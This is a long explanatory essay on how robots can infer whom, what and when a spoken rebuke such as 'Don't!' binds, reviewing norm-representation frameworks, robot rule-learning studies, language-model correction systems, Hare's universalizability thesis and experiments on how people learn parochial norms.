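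Social scientists have a notation that keeps these positions apart. In 1995, Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions*, proposed a syntax for the rules, norms and shared strategies that structure how people act together. The *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020) develops it further. The component that identifies who is bound has the slightly misleading name "Attributes". It covers the actor that is expected to act or refrain, along with any descriptors of that actor. Take the sentence "Delivery robots without a sealed tray must not take mugs from the ward desk during rounds, or else the charge nurse will switch them off":

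| Component | Part of the sentence |
|---|---|
| Attributes | Delivery robots without a sealed tray |
| Deontic | Must not |
| Aim | Take |
| Object | Mugs |
| Context | From the ward desk, during rounds |
| Or else | The charge nurse will switch them off |

The actor may also be a company. If the hospital requires the supplier to keep its robots out of the kitchen, the rule binds the supplier. The robots still need information about the kitchen, because the supplier can hardly comply otherwise.

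The codebook's default is that a statement with no explicit condition holds "under all conditions". A robot also needs a default for a prohibition that doesn't specify who it applies to. If the robot fills in "me", the next robot will repeat the offence. Filling in "everyone" may lead it to object when the cleaner collects the mugs. It could also enter "unknown", which would at least show a planner or an engineer that somebody still has to find out who the prohibition covers.

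### Writing norms for roles

Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, write norms for roles rather than for individual robots. They use a separate mapping to record which robots and people have those roles.

In this framework, an institution consists of roles, actions, artefacts and norms. Like the rules of football, it doesn't specify particular players or objects. A typical norm has a qualifier and a triple, such as must((goalkeeper, defend, ownGoal)) or mustNot((referee, play, footballField)). A mapping called a grounding then connects roles to agents, actions to physical behaviours, and artefacts to objects. Children in a meadow might map the goal posts to two trees and the goalkeeper to a boy called Tom. A robot football tournament would use a different grounding for the same institution.

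The nurse's rule could be mustNot((Porter, Clear, StaffMug)). To use it in a second hospital, an engineer would leave the norm alone and write a new mapping:

| Element of the norm | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Porter | Robots 7 and 12 | One robot and two people |
| Clear | Grip and lift | Push onto a tray |
| StaffMug | Mugs on the ward desk | Mugs on the staff-room shelf |

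Formally, the meaning of a norm is the set of possible courses of events that comply with it. A must norm requires every agent in the role to perform the action at least once. The natural counterpart for mustNot is that no agent in the role ever performs it. The norm therefore binds a new robot from the moment somebody maps it to Porter until somebody removes it from that role.

A mapping of agents to roles is admissible only if each agent can do what its role obliges it to do and the number of agents in each role stays within set limits. These limits are norms too, and they could express the nurse's complaint about crowding. For example, a maximum of one for the role "robot at the desk" would prevent crowding without banning any particular robot for good.

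Tomic and colleagues tried the system on a chase game for children. A runner visits letters on the floor and says a word beginning with each, while a catcher follows. At first, a wheeled robot played the runner and another robot played the catcher. The catcher couldn't drive to a chosen spot, but it could follow a radio-tag reader, which fits under a robot or in a special shoe. The researchers then replaced the robot runner with a child by changing only the mapping from agents to roles. This shows that the swap is possible, but they don't report any measure of how well the game went. The game also involved no prohibitions, only norms about what the players should do and where.

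Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, tested the idea more thoroughly in simulation. Robby, a robot in a shop, had to pick up a battery and then pay for it at the till. It learned by trial and error, with a reward for fulfilling all the norms. One version observed everything about the shop's 13 items, which took 162 numbers. Another received details only about the things that the mapping connected to the norms, which took 39. Only one of ten training runs succeeded with the full input, while almost all did with the reduced input.

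The reduced version also transferred to new tasks. When the researchers mapped "goods" to a drill instead of the battery, Robby fetched the drill and paid for it without retraining. They then moved what it had learned to Forky, a robot half as fast in a larger factory yard, where boxes moved along a conveyor belt. Forky took the role of buyer, "get goods" became lifting a box, and "pay" became leaving it at a disposal hatch. Forky did this in most episodes, while a robot that learned from scratch in the yard made no progress in 4 million steps. Training Forky in the yard for another 200,000 steps didn't improve the transferred behaviour, and Forky's reward began to fall.

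The transfer to the factory yard, where nobody buys anything, worked because fetching a box and taking it to a hatch requires much the same movements as shopping, and because a person had decided that leaving the box counts as paying. This is good evidence that a learned skill can move between sites, but weaker evidence that a social norm can, because whoever writes the mapping still has to judge which acts and roles correspond. A hospital that wants to reuse the mug rule would have to decide whether its cleaning robot counts as a porter, which is very close to asking what the nurse meant.

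### The same rule with four subjects

A subject slot turns the nurse's ban into something like F(subject, take mug, ward desk). The subject could be this robot, delivery robots, all robots, or anyone but ward staff. The crosses show which agents each version binds:

| Subject | Robot 7, which heard her | Another delivery robot | Cleaning robot | Visitor | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This robot | × | | | | |
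| Delivery robots | × | × | | | |
| All robots | × | × | × | | |
| Anyone but ward staff | × | × | × | × | |

The column for robot 7 is the same in every row. The robot will leave the mugs alone whichever version it has stored, so you can't tell from its own compliance whether it learned correctly who the prohibition applies to. An error would show only in what it tells other robots, or in what it expects of them and of people.

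Even "this robot" can be unclear. If the hospital replaces robot 7's body and restores its software from a backup, a rule tied to the old body's serial number no longer applies, but one tied to the software does. A rule tied to the job passes to whichever machine takes over the round. A ban on "anyone but ward staff" depends even more on how the hospital classifies agents. If a manager registers the delivery robots as ward staff, perhaps only so that doors open for them, the ban will no longer cover them.

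In this example each class contains the one above it in the table, so a rule for all robots automatically covers delivery robots. Software can store such classes as a hierarchy in which each class inherits the norms of the classes that contain it. Tomic and colleagues mention an older framework for software agents, MOISE+, in which roles can inherit from one another. They also suggest that a robot that knows petrol stations are a kind of trading institution could infer that it has to pay at one, but they left such links between institutions for future work.

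Kinds and roles don't form a single hierarchy, though. Robot 7 is a delivery robot whatever it is doing, but it is a porter only while it has that job. It may need both labels at once, but the 2018 system allowed each agent only one role. The 2019 definition allows several, so robot 7 could be both a porter and a guest on the ward.

### Exceptions and more specific rules

Suppose the ward forbids all robots to clear the desk, and then buys a dishwashing robot for precisely that job:

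- r3: robots typically must not clear the desk.
- r4: dishwashing robots typically may clear the desk.

Defeasible logic can handle this if r4 ranks above r3. The robot can often work out this ranking itself from a hierarchy of classes. Dishwashing robots are a subclass of robots, so r4 is more specific and takes precedence.

This method fails when neither rule is more specific than the other. Suppose that robots must not clear the desk and that porters must. Robot 7 is both a robot and a porter, and neither class contains the other. Logicians call this pattern the Nixon diamond, after Richard Nixon, who would be expected to be a pacifist as a Quaker but not as a Republican. The method also fails when one rule is narrower about who it covers and the other is narrower about when it applies. For example, delivery robots must never clear the desk, but any robot may clear it when there is a spill.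 A robot facing such a conflict should probably ask which rule to follow.

The more specific rule can also come from the wrong person. Suppose the hospital forbids all robots to touch patients' notes, and a visitor tells robot 7 to move them just this once. The visitor's instruction is more specific than the hospital's rule, but the robot should still refuse. Von Wright's authority slot is useful here because a robot that records who issued each rule can compare the issuers before it compares the classes.

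The ward can write an exception in two ways. It can build the exception into the subject, as in "anyone but ward staff must not take mugs", or it can forbid everyone and add a permission, "ward staff may take mugs". The first gives nurses only what von Wright calls a weak permission, meaning that no norm forbids the act, so a later rule that nobody may touch anything on the desk during an inspection binds them. The second gives them a strong permission, meaning that the authority's norms cover the act and allow it. The inspection rule conflicts with that permission, and a robot that always prefers the rule with the more specific subject would conclude that nurses may still take their mugs.

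Legislators face the same choices when they put a new machine into an existing class. Several US states treat sidewalk delivery robots as pedestrians for some purposes. A 2017 Florida law gave "personal delivery devices" on sidewalks and crosswalks the rights and duties of pedestrians, but required them to yield to pedestrians and not interfere with them unreasonably. This meant the legislature didn't have to write new rules for every crossing and signal.

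Pedestrians have to obey traffic signals, and drivers have to stop for pedestrians. If robots are given the position of pedestrians, drivers therefore have to stop for robots too. A robot's duty to yield to pedestrians is a more specific rule, so it overrides the equal standing with pedestrians that the robot would otherwise inherit. In this exception, "pedestrians" has to mean people. If it included robots, two robots that met on a narrow pavement would each have to let the other go first.

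## How can a robot tell from a rebuke which objects, places and situations it covers?

Slots for context and subject are no use to a robot that has nothing to put in them. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a robot that fills some of them from what people tell it. In their example, a cleaning robot tries to pick up a mug that nobody seems to be using, and someone says "Don't, that's Casey's!" People hear this as one piece of information, but Tan and colleagues count three, and their system stores each in a different place:

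| Message | Where the system stores it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| The mug belongs to Casey | A graph that links objects to people | A probability that Casey owns the mug |
| The robot must not pick up this mug | A database of verdicts on single objects | forbid(pickUp, mug) |
| The reason is that it belongs to Casey | A list of general rules | forbid pickUp if ownedBy Casey |

Any of the three can change without the others. If Casey gives the mug away, the fact about ownership changes but the rule about Casey's things stays the same. The database also holds exceptions. For example, a robot may be allowed to handle everything Blake owns except one favourite pencil.

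For each object, the graph stores a separate probability that each person owns it, and these can add up to more than 1 because people share things. The probabilities determine how strongly a rule about ownership applies. Suppose the robot is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the only person it knows of, and has a rule against throwing away owned objects. The rule then forbids throwing away the wallet to degree 0.75, and the robot keeps to the rule if that exceeds a threshold chosen by the user. All the rules prohibit actions by the robot itself, and it may do anything they don't forbid.

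### From single verdicts to a rule

Programs that learn rules from examples usually start with a large, fixed set of them. A robot at work gets one verdict at a time, and now and then somebody states a rule outright. Tan and colleagues therefore wrote four procedures, one for each kind of input:

- **A ban on one object.** The robot starts with an empty rule, which forbids the action on everything. It adds conditions so that the rule still covers the banned object but as few permitted ones as possible. If the result is good enough, it joins the list.
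- **A permission for one object.** The robot finds every rule that wrongly forbids the object. Within each, it looks for a narrower rule that covers the object and as few banned ones as possible, and cuts that piece out.
- **A stated ban.** The robot adds conditions to avoid forbidding objects it already has permission to handle, and then adopts the narrowed ban.
- **A stated permission.** The robot narrows it until it covers as few banned objects as possible, and cuts what is left out of its existing rules.

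Suppose a robot on the ward can check only who owns an object and where the object is. It might learn as follows:

| Event | Verdict stored | Rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| It takes an unowned tray from the desk, and a nurse says that's fine | allow(pickUp, tray) | None |
| It reaches for Casey's mug on the desk and hears "Don't!" | forbid(pickUp, mug) | Don't pick up anything that has an owner |
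| It reaches for Robin's pen in the kitchen and hears "Go ahead" | allow(pickUp, pen) | Don't pick up anything owned by someone other than Robin |
| Casey says "Don't take things from this desk" | None | As above, and don't pick up owned things from the desk |

When the robot hears "Don't!", a rule with no conditions covers the mug, but it also covers the tray, which was allowed. Adding the condition "has an owner" excludes the tray, while "on the desk" would not, because the tray was there too. "Belongs to Casey" would have fitted the two verdicts equally well, so the wider rule is a guess. The robot has to guess again with the pen. It exempts Robin's belongings when it could have exempted the kitchen, and it may now take Robin's mug anywhere but the desk.

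Casey's statement also covers the tray, which conflicts with an earlier permission in the record. The robot therefore narrows the prohibition by adding the condition "has an owner". If Casey did mean to include the tray, the robot has let an old permission override an explicit instruction.

Tan and colleagues justify this narrowing with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of quantity and relevance, which roughly require speakers to give as much information as the listener needs and to keep to the point. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "while I'm using it" but leave that out because it's clear from the context. Hardly anyone says "my stuff" when they mean everybody's, because the wider rule is just as easy to state. So the system narrows a stated rule but never widens it, though it can still learn the wider rule from separate verdicts on other people's things.

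### How well the robot learned

Tan and colleagues tested the system in simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three agents. Each agent owned five blocks and the other five had no owner. The hidden rules were not to throw away owned blocks, not to pick up agent 2's blocks and not to collect red ones. The robot received verdicts on all the blocks, half of them or a quarter. It either knew the owners for certain or was only 40% to 80% sure. The figures are the accuracy of the learned rules, averaged over 100 trials:

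| Verdicts given | Owners certain | Owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.995 | 0.889 |
| Half | 0.945 | 0.842 |
| A quarter | 0.787 | 0.761 |

A robot that learns nothing and assumes that everything is allowed has an accuracy of 0.583, because it is right about 5 of the 20 blocks for throwing away, 15 for picking up and about 15 for collecting. With a quarter of the verdicts, the learned rules are clearly more accurate, but accuracy overstates how well they identify what is forbidden. Their F1 score, which combines the share of forbidden cases they catch with the share of their bans that are correct, is only about 0.52.

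When the robot was given at least half the verdicts and knew the owners for certain, the rules it learned meant roughly the same as the true ones. With less information, its rules often meant something quite different, although they still predicted about three quarters of the verdicts correctly.

In another test, the robot had to collect or throw away all 20 blocks and was corrected after every mistake. It averaged 6.30 mistakes when collecting and 6.32 when throwing away, compared with 8.75 and 15 for a robot that assumes everything is allowed. The simulated teacher also corrected it for holding back unnecessarily, which people on a ward seldom do. When no correction came, the robot recorded its own prediction as confirmed. This is sensible if somebody is watching, but on a night shift a robot could record many permissions that nobody had confirmed.

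Tan and colleagues also filmed the system on Baxter, a two-armed robot. When Baxter is about to throw away a red object, a user says "No Baxter, that's mine!" Baxter then leaves the other red objects alone, because it predicts from their appearance and other cues that they have the same owner. A second person asks it to throw one of them away, and it refuses. He then claims to be the object's only owner, asks again, and Baxter complies. The ban was tied to the first user's property, so the rule worked as designed, but Baxter would also have complied if the claim were a lie.

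### A new rule or a wrong belief?

An unexpected rebuke has at least two explanations. Suppose the robot's only rule is to leave owned things alone, and someone says "Don't!" about a cup that the robot thinks probably has no owner. The cup may have an owner after all, or there may be a rule the robot doesn't know.

If the robot trusts its rules, it can work out the owner with Bayes' rule:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

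Suppose the robot knows of only one person, Casey, and gives a probability of 0.3 to the cup being Casey's. If the cup is Casey's, the rule forbids taking it, so P(forbidden | owned) is 1. The robot knows no other reason for a ban, so P(forbidden) is 0.3, and P(owned | forbidden) is 1 × 0.3 / 0.3 = 1. A one-word rebuke has made the robot certain that the cup is Casey's. If the robot also had a rule against taking anything from the desk, and the cup stood there, P(forbidden) would be 1 and P(owned | forbidden) would remain 0.3, because the desk rule already explains the ban. The calculation is correct only if the robot's list of rules is complete, which is in doubt.

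Tan and colleagues would have preferred to infer rules and ownership together, but they had no principled way to say in advance how likely each possible rule was, so they used a threshold. If more than 10% of the verdicts people have given conflict with the current rules, the robot looks for a new rule. Otherwise it keeps its rules and revises its beliefs about who owns what.

This makes the answer depend on the length of the record. If the rules have predicted five verdicts correctly and the sixth is a surprise, the conflict rate is 1/6, or 17%, and the robot looks for a new rule. After 30 correct predictions, three surprises raise the rate to only 3/33, or 9%, so the robot attributes all three to ownership and reconsiders its rules at the fourth. An experienced robot probably should be slower to change its rules, but if the ward introduces a rule about infection control, the robot will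 first conclude that several cups have owners it didn't know about.

The speaker may also be wrong, and the mug may be Robin's. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) describes a method for simulated agents that act through text. The agent updates its beliefs directly from its own observations, but it treats a user's correction as a hypothesis until the evidence implies or contradicts it, or until the agent has checked it. That suits a claim such as "that's Casey's", which the robot might be able to check, better than it suits the ban itself, since a robot that hears "Don't!" should presumably stop before it investigates.

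### What a reason adds

If the person adds a reason, the robot has much less to guess. For the same mug on the same desk, "It's still half full", "that's Casey's" and "the notes are open" each point to a different feature of the situation. Without a reason, the rebuke can be ambiguous. *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that sets a glass of water beside a laptop near the edge of a table, and a person who says "Not there." The person may object to the glass being near the laptop or near the edge, and it matters which as soon as somebody moves the laptop.

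A reason identifies the feature but not how far to generalise it. "That's Casey's" could support a rule about Casey's things or about everyone's. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (Lee, Dennler and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to decide how far. Its system, FLEX, plans a robot's movements using a list of features, such as the distance to a certain object. When a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model adds the laptop to the list as something to avoid, widens "laptop" to "electronics" because it infers that the purpose is to prevent damage, and removes features that don't matter, such as the distance to a wooden bowl.

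Grice's argument for a narrow reading, that a speaker who meant all electronics could have said so, depends on the speaker having chosen between a narrow and a wide wording. Someone who sees coffee tilting over a laptop names the laptop because it is there. The argument therefore works better for a rule stated at leisure than for a rebuke, where the speaker's purpose is probably a better guide than the noun they used.

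Lee and colleagues tested FLEX on seven small navigation problems, scored from 0 (worst possible path) to 1 (best). On problems that required only generalising, FLEX scored 0.91 and a method that could only add features scored 0.59. Both scored 1.00 on problems that required only adding a feature. In a study with 12 people who typed their own corrections, participants rated FLEX as better at understanding their intent than either of two rival methods.

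The experimenters had fixed the preferences in advance, though, so the participants weren't expressing their own wishes. The things to avoid also formed obvious classes: electronics for a robot carrying coffee, flammable objects for one with a candle, and fragile objects for one with a bowling ball. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences, because the model relies on common sense. A ward where people wash their own mugs but let a robot take their plates would be a much harder test.

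### Remembering cases and generalising from them

Several other recent systems use language models to turn spoken corrections into lasting guidance. Christie, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills*, collected 224 corrections from 20 people who watched a simulated robot arm attempt 20 tasks. A language model rephrased each correction and tried to extract a wider lesson. For example, it might turn a complaint that the arm had hit the table into advice to stay at a safe height in any task. Later it grouped similar corrections and condensed them. In five attempts at each of five new tasks, a real arm succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 60% for an earlier method that stores corrections without condensing them. Without the grouping step, the real arm still succeeded 84% of the time, so grouping made little difference there, although it had helped a great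 deal in simulation.

These corrections were about how to move, and the method may not carry over to norms. When two corrections contradict each other, the system keeps whichever agrees with code that has already worked. That is a good test for opening a toaster, but not for norms, because the robot can successfully take Casey's mug even when it shouldn't. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by recording separately whether a movement succeeded and whether it was acceptable.

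Other designs leave the scope almost entirely to the language model. The system in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) stores each correction as a short rule or piece of code, and gives the model the full history whenever the model writes a new program for the robot. *Learning to Forget* (2026) uses feedback to decide what a robot should remember. It prompts the model to merge similar rules "without hallucinating too general rules", but doesn't define "too general". The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) more concretely recommends storing what the robot observed, what the correction was and what happened next, so that the robot can check on a later attempt whether the same condition holds. For instance, if a remedy worked on a connector that jammed because of high resistance, the robot shouldn't repeat it when a connector jams because of poor alignment.

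Zhang and colleagues compared memory and rules directly. Their "scope ladder" first checks whether the robot has already received a verdict on the same action in a nearly identical scene. If so, it reuses that verdict. Otherwise, it combines predictions from three components: a memory of similar scenes, about 1,800 candidate rules, and a simple statistical learner for requirements that the rules can't express. It gives more weight to the components that have better predicted earlier verdicts.

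The main test used 150 simulated tabletops with 36 scored jobs on each. In new scenes, a robot using the ladder took 12.4 wrong actions per 100 jobs, and a robot with memory alone took 15.1. When many scenes repeated, the figures were 6.9 and 9.4. In an earlier study of the components, rules without memory did better than memory alone in new scenes but worse when scenes repeated. This result supports Tan and colleagues' decision to keep the verdict on a single mug even after the robot has derived a rule from it.

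Zhang and colleagues then compared the ladder with an agent built on the language model gpt-6.1-sol, which could look up earlier cases and edit its own written rules. Each did 120 jobs with a simulated robot. The ladder completed 96 acceptably and the agent 94. The agent chose a wrong action 9 times, compared with 13 for the ladder, but 7 of the agent's jobs failed because it took too long to decide. An earlier test with a much smaller model had gone badly because most of the rules it wrote were too narrow.

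The ladder was weaker when a requirement changed without warning, because it kept applying verdicts from before the change. In the 30 jobs after such changes, it completed 21 and the agent 23. The gap was wider in a second comparison, with an adapted version of the system from *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which keeps a memory of each user's preferences and can revise it. That system completed 22 of 30 jobs after a change and the ladder 17, although the ladder did better overall, completing 96 of 120 jobs against 90. These comparisons are small, and all the feedback was simulated and correct, whereas a real nurse will sometimes object to the wrong thing.

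### Asking the speaker

A robot can also ask, and the useful questions are about cases that its candidate rules treat differently. If it doesn't know whether "Don't!" covered only Casey's things or everyone's, it can find out by asking, "May I take Robin's mug?" It would learn nothing by asking about Casey's pen, because both rules forbid taking it.

*EgoAsk* (2026) describes a household robot that looks for such gaps before it speaks. A language model lists what the robot might need to know about a personal object, along with each item's scope, the situations in which it matters and the decisions that depend on it. The system then checks the list against the robot's stored memory of the object and its user, so that the robot doesn't ask for information it already has.

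In the tabletop study by Zhang and colleagues, the robot could ask up to three questions per site, each carrying half the penalty of a wrong action. It asked when it put the probability that its best option was acceptable between 25% and 75%. Asking questions reduced the ladder's errors in new scenes from 12.4 to 11.1 per 100 jobs, and the memory-only robot's from 15.1 to 13.0. The ladder used 1.65 questions per site and the memory-only robot 2.79, so a robot that generalises better needs to ask less. The benefit is modest given that each answer provided the correct verdict on every option in view, whereas a nurse would more likely say yes or no to one. Somewhat surprisingly, a method designed to choose questions about scope did no better than the simple probability rule.

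Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how disruptive the interruption is. In the comparison with the language-model agent, the ladder had 96 acceptable completions, 12 completed wrong actions and 6 questions, and the agent had 94, 8 and 11. If an acceptable completion earns one point, a wrong action loses one and a question loses c, the ladder scores 84 − 6c and the agent 86 − 11c. The agent therefore scores higher when c is below 0.4, and the ladder when c is above 0.4. Pepper's limit of three questions per place reflected the same concern, but none of these studies measured how much people mind being asked.

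### Watching people who follow the rules

If nobody explains the rebuke or has time for questions, the robot can watch what others do. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (2025), built a learner that relies entirely on watching agents known to follow the norms. If these agents all do the same thing in a given state, the learner treats that action as obligatory. If they do different things, it treats each as permitted. It assumes that any action it hasn't seen is forbidden, unless it has instructions or evidence to the contrary. Tan and colleagues use the opposite default, allowing everything until somebody objects.

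Scheutz and Little tested the learner in a simulated supermarket, where it had to walk to the shopping baskets. From 1,000 demonstrations, it derived an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 positions where it had a decision to make. It then completed the task almost every time from the start of its own training, while an ordinary trial-and-error learner took about 1,500 attempts to become reliable. Scheutz and Little's learner also broke no norms, but this follows from the set-up, because it copied only the actions of agents that broke none, and every action in the simulation had its intended effect.

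Such a learner can't distinguish what people must do from what they find convenient. If every shopper takes the shortest route past the cheese, it concludes that the other routes are forbidden. Scheutz and Little admit this, and also that the learned states may be too narrow to apply in a supermarket with a different layout. As part of their remedy, they compare whole shopping trips. Where two shoppers' routes cross, the learner checks what has changed since the previous crossing. From two trips with different shopping lists, it inferred that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. These obligations don't mention positions, so they could apply in another shop.

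If the robot at the ward desk sees porters clear cups every afternoon, it becomes unlikely that clearing the desk is always forbidden. But this inference assumes that all agents follow the same norms, as Scheutz and Little explicitly do, and it fails if the nurse objects only to robots clearing the desk.

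## Does a rebuke bind this robot, all robots or everyone?

When a nurse says "Don't do that!" to a robot that is about to take a mug, the rebuke clearly binds that robot. But she hasn't named anyone, so whether it also binds a robot in the next corridor, or the cleaner, depends partly on what she was doing when she said it.

### A command or a judgment?

She may simply have given an order. An order to one robot need not extend to any other agent, and she could give the next robot the opposite order without contradicting herself. If she meant that the robot *ought* not to take the mug, she must be prepared to make the same judgment about every precisely similar situation, including merely possible ones. Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, calls this property of moral judgments "universalizability". Bennett (1960), in *Moral Argument*, a mostly sympathetic reply to an earlier paper by Hare,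 holds that this property is what separates moral judgments from commands and expressions of taste.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives Hare's example. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. If B merely resolves to have A locked up, we may have no argument against him. But if he claims that he *ought* to do it, he relies on a principle under which C ought to have him locked up too. Likewise, a nurse who thinks that one ought not to take mugs from the desk is committed to thinking that she ought not to take them either, unless she can point to a relevant difference between herself and the robot.

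The robot can't tell an order from a moral judgment by the grammar. On Hare's theory, "you ought not to do that" entails the imperative "don't do that", so a nurse who has a norm in mind may well say only the imperative, and so may a nurse who wants the robot out of her way. Asking "Why not?" is a better test. Someone giving an order can answer "because I say so", but Bennett holds that a person who makes a moral judgment must be able, when challenged, to produce a principle that supports it. She needn't have had the principle in mind when she spoke, as long as she now accepts it and makes the judgment only because she accepts it.

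Hare's thesis is about moral judgments, and a rule about mugs is hardly a moral one. But the same reasoning seems to apply to ward rules, because a nurse who appeals to what people on the ward demand of each other is relying on more than her own wish.

### When is being a robot a relevant difference?

Hare calls a principle universal if it mentions no individuals, however specific it is otherwise, so a universal principle need not bind everyone. "No robot may take mugs from a ward desk" is as universal as "nobody may take mugs from a ward desk", only less general. "Robot 7 may not take mugs" is not universal, because it names an individual.

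This makes "only this robot" an odd reading of an "ought". A mere difference of identity can't be relevant, so if robots 7 and 12 are the same model and do the same job in the same conditions, the nurse can't consistently hold that robot 7 ought to leave the mug and robot 12 may take it. She can if robot 7's gripper leaks oil, since that is a general feature that any robot might have. But universalizability gives her no reason to prefer "all robots" to "everyone", because being a robot is a general feature too. Whether it is relevant depends on why she objected:

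| Reason for the objection | Whom it covers |
|---|---|
| The mug is still half full | Everyone |
| The robot's camera would film the patients' notes | Anyone with a running camera, including a visitor with a phone |
| The gripper leaks oil | Robot 7 until somebody repairs it, and any other robot with the same fault |
| Patients want to find a person at the desk, not a machine | All robots |

Only the last reason is about robots as such. When the reason is the camera or the gripper, a rule about robots would needlessly cover some machines that lack the relevant feature and miss some people who have it.

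Bennett discusses an objection that limits the usefulness of the thesis. A speaker can always make a principle so detailed that it covers only one case, such as "no delivery robot with a scratched side panel may take a half-full blue mug at 9.04 during rounds". This principle mentions no individual, yet it commits the nurse to nothing about any other robot she will ever meet. Bennett first requires the principle to leave out some features of the case, but concedes that it could still be too detailed to cover a second real case.

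He answers that the thesis is useful in argument. Suppose the nurse says that it is wrong to take mugs from the desk, and her critic objects that the cleaner takes them every evening. The nurse can reply that the cleaner is wrong too, or she can add a condition to her principle. One of these replies is always open to her, so she never has to concede. But the only condition that saves her judgment may be one she would be embarrassed to call relevant, such as Bennett's example, the colour of the agent's skin.

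That pressure is probably much weaker when the agent is a machine. Few people would be embarrassed to say that it matters whether a robot or a colleague is handling their things, so the nurse can easily add "and it was a robot". A robot therefore can't conclude that her rule also binds people just because she ought to be consistent. But it can use the critic's method and ask whether the cleaner may take the mug.

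In practice, a learned rule can also only be so detailed. Hare points out that people have to learn principles simple enough to cover many situations that share a few important features. Otherwise they would meet each new situation unprepared, like a driver who has to work out afresh at every moment what to do with the steering wheel. A robot that stored the rule about 9.04 couldn't use it at 9.05. But a simple rule doesn't settle whether the differences in each new case matter.

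### How people infer whom a rule binds

Children face much the same problem. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites an analysis of parent-child conversations which found that parents rarely teach young children moral rules explicitly, and that when they do, they typically say "no!" or "don't!". Yet children learn that some norms are parochial, binding only some groups, while others are inclusive, binding everyone in the population. For instance, only cashiers may take money from the till, but few people remember being given a list of everyone who may not.

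Partington and colleagues asked 480 adults to work out a rule on an imaginary island with about 100 inhabitants. In most versions, two groups lived there, the Hibbles and the Glerks, and about 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video highlighted four ribbon-wearers from one group, labelling each "This is against the rule." Participants then judged whether other ribbon-wearers were breaking the rule: another member of the same group, a member of the other group, and a purple, spiky visitor called a Zorg. A second round used hats.

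The researchers varied how much of the population belonged to the group with the four offenders. It was 20%, 50%, 80% or, on an island with only one group, 100%. Participants nearly always applied the rule to another member of the offenders' group (83% to 92% of the time). Their other judgments depended on the group's size:

| Offenders' group as a share of the island | Rule applied to the other group | Rule applied to the visitor |
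|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 42% |
| 50% | 39% | 48% |
| 80% | 48% | 53% |
| 100% | 71% | 72% |

If all four offenders come from a small minority, the rule is probably about that minority, because this would be unlikely under a rule for everyone. If they all come from a large majority, that is weaker evidence of a rule for the majority alone, because it could easily happen under a rule for everyone.

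On the islands with two groups, people applied the rule to the visitor more often than to the other group, possibly because they had seen members of the other group wear ribbons without anyone objecting but had not seen any Zorgs. If people think about machines in the same way, they might more readily expect a rule to bind a new type of robot arriving on the ward than to bind agents they have seen ignoring it.

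The second study involved 120 children aged 5 to 8, who saw either the 20% or the 80% version over a video call. The older children reasoned much like the adults. Those aged 7 and 8 applied the rule only to the offenders' group in 17 of 51 trials when that group was a small minority, and in 8 of 45 when it was the majority. The 5- and 6-year-olds did so in 4 of 47 and 7 of 45 trials respectively, and mostly applied the rule to everybody. These counts exclude the 22% of trials in which a child didn't apply the rule even to the offenders' own group. But when asked to state the rule in their own words, even the younger children who gave a usable answer took the size of the group into account.

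The children stated 198 rules clearly enough to classify, of which 109 were inclusive and 75 were parochial. Only 10 were of the kind "only certain Glerks cannot wear hats", the closest equivalent of the narrowest reading of a rebuke, "only this robot". However, the children had seen four offenders rather than one, which makes a rule about particular individuals less natural.

### A bias towards groups or towards everyone?

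Many psychologists instead explain parochial norms with what Partington and colleagues call the automatic group bias account. They hold that merely thinking of people as a group makes a learner treat the group's habits as rules that bind its members. In experiments by Roberts and colleagues, for example, children heard that Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones, and most said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat red berries. Some supporters of this account argue that the bias evolved because people needed to coordinate with their own group.

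Partington and colleagues designed the island experiments to separate the two explanations. The groups always had names, and ribbons were equally common in both, so a bias triggered by group membership alone should have produced the same share of parochial answers whatever the size of the group. Among adults and older children, the share varied with group size. Partington and colleagues claim that group bias isn't needed to explain how people acquire parochial norms, but they don't rule out that it plays a part in real life. They also note that the earlier experiments used general statements about a group, whereas theirs used labelled violations.

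A meta-analysis, *Is children's norm learning rational?* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2021), points the same way. It combined 40 results from 1,369 children aged 4 to 13. Earlier researchers had counted it as bias if children gave more parochial answers than random guessing would produce. The meta-analysis instead compared the answers with what the children's evidence made most probable. By that standard, the children were either about right or too ready to apply a new norm to everyone.

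In the island experiments, Partington and colleagues measured this inclusive tendency against a model that used Bayes' rule and began with no preference between a parochial and an inclusive rule. The model uses the *size principle*: when examples are drawn from the true category, the smallest category that contains them all gains the most support. In symbols, the probability of seeing *n* violations if hypothesis *h* is true is

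P(violations | h) = (1 / size of h)ⁿ

When the offenders' group makes up 20% of the island, the four violations favour the parochial rule by (1/0.2)⁴ = 625 to 1. The model therefore gives the inclusive rule a probability below 1%, but adults applied the rule to the other group 28% of the time and children 52%. When the offenders' group makes up 80%, the violations favour the parochial rule by only about 2.4 to 1, and the model predicts 29% inclusive judgments, compared with 48% for adults and 55% for children.

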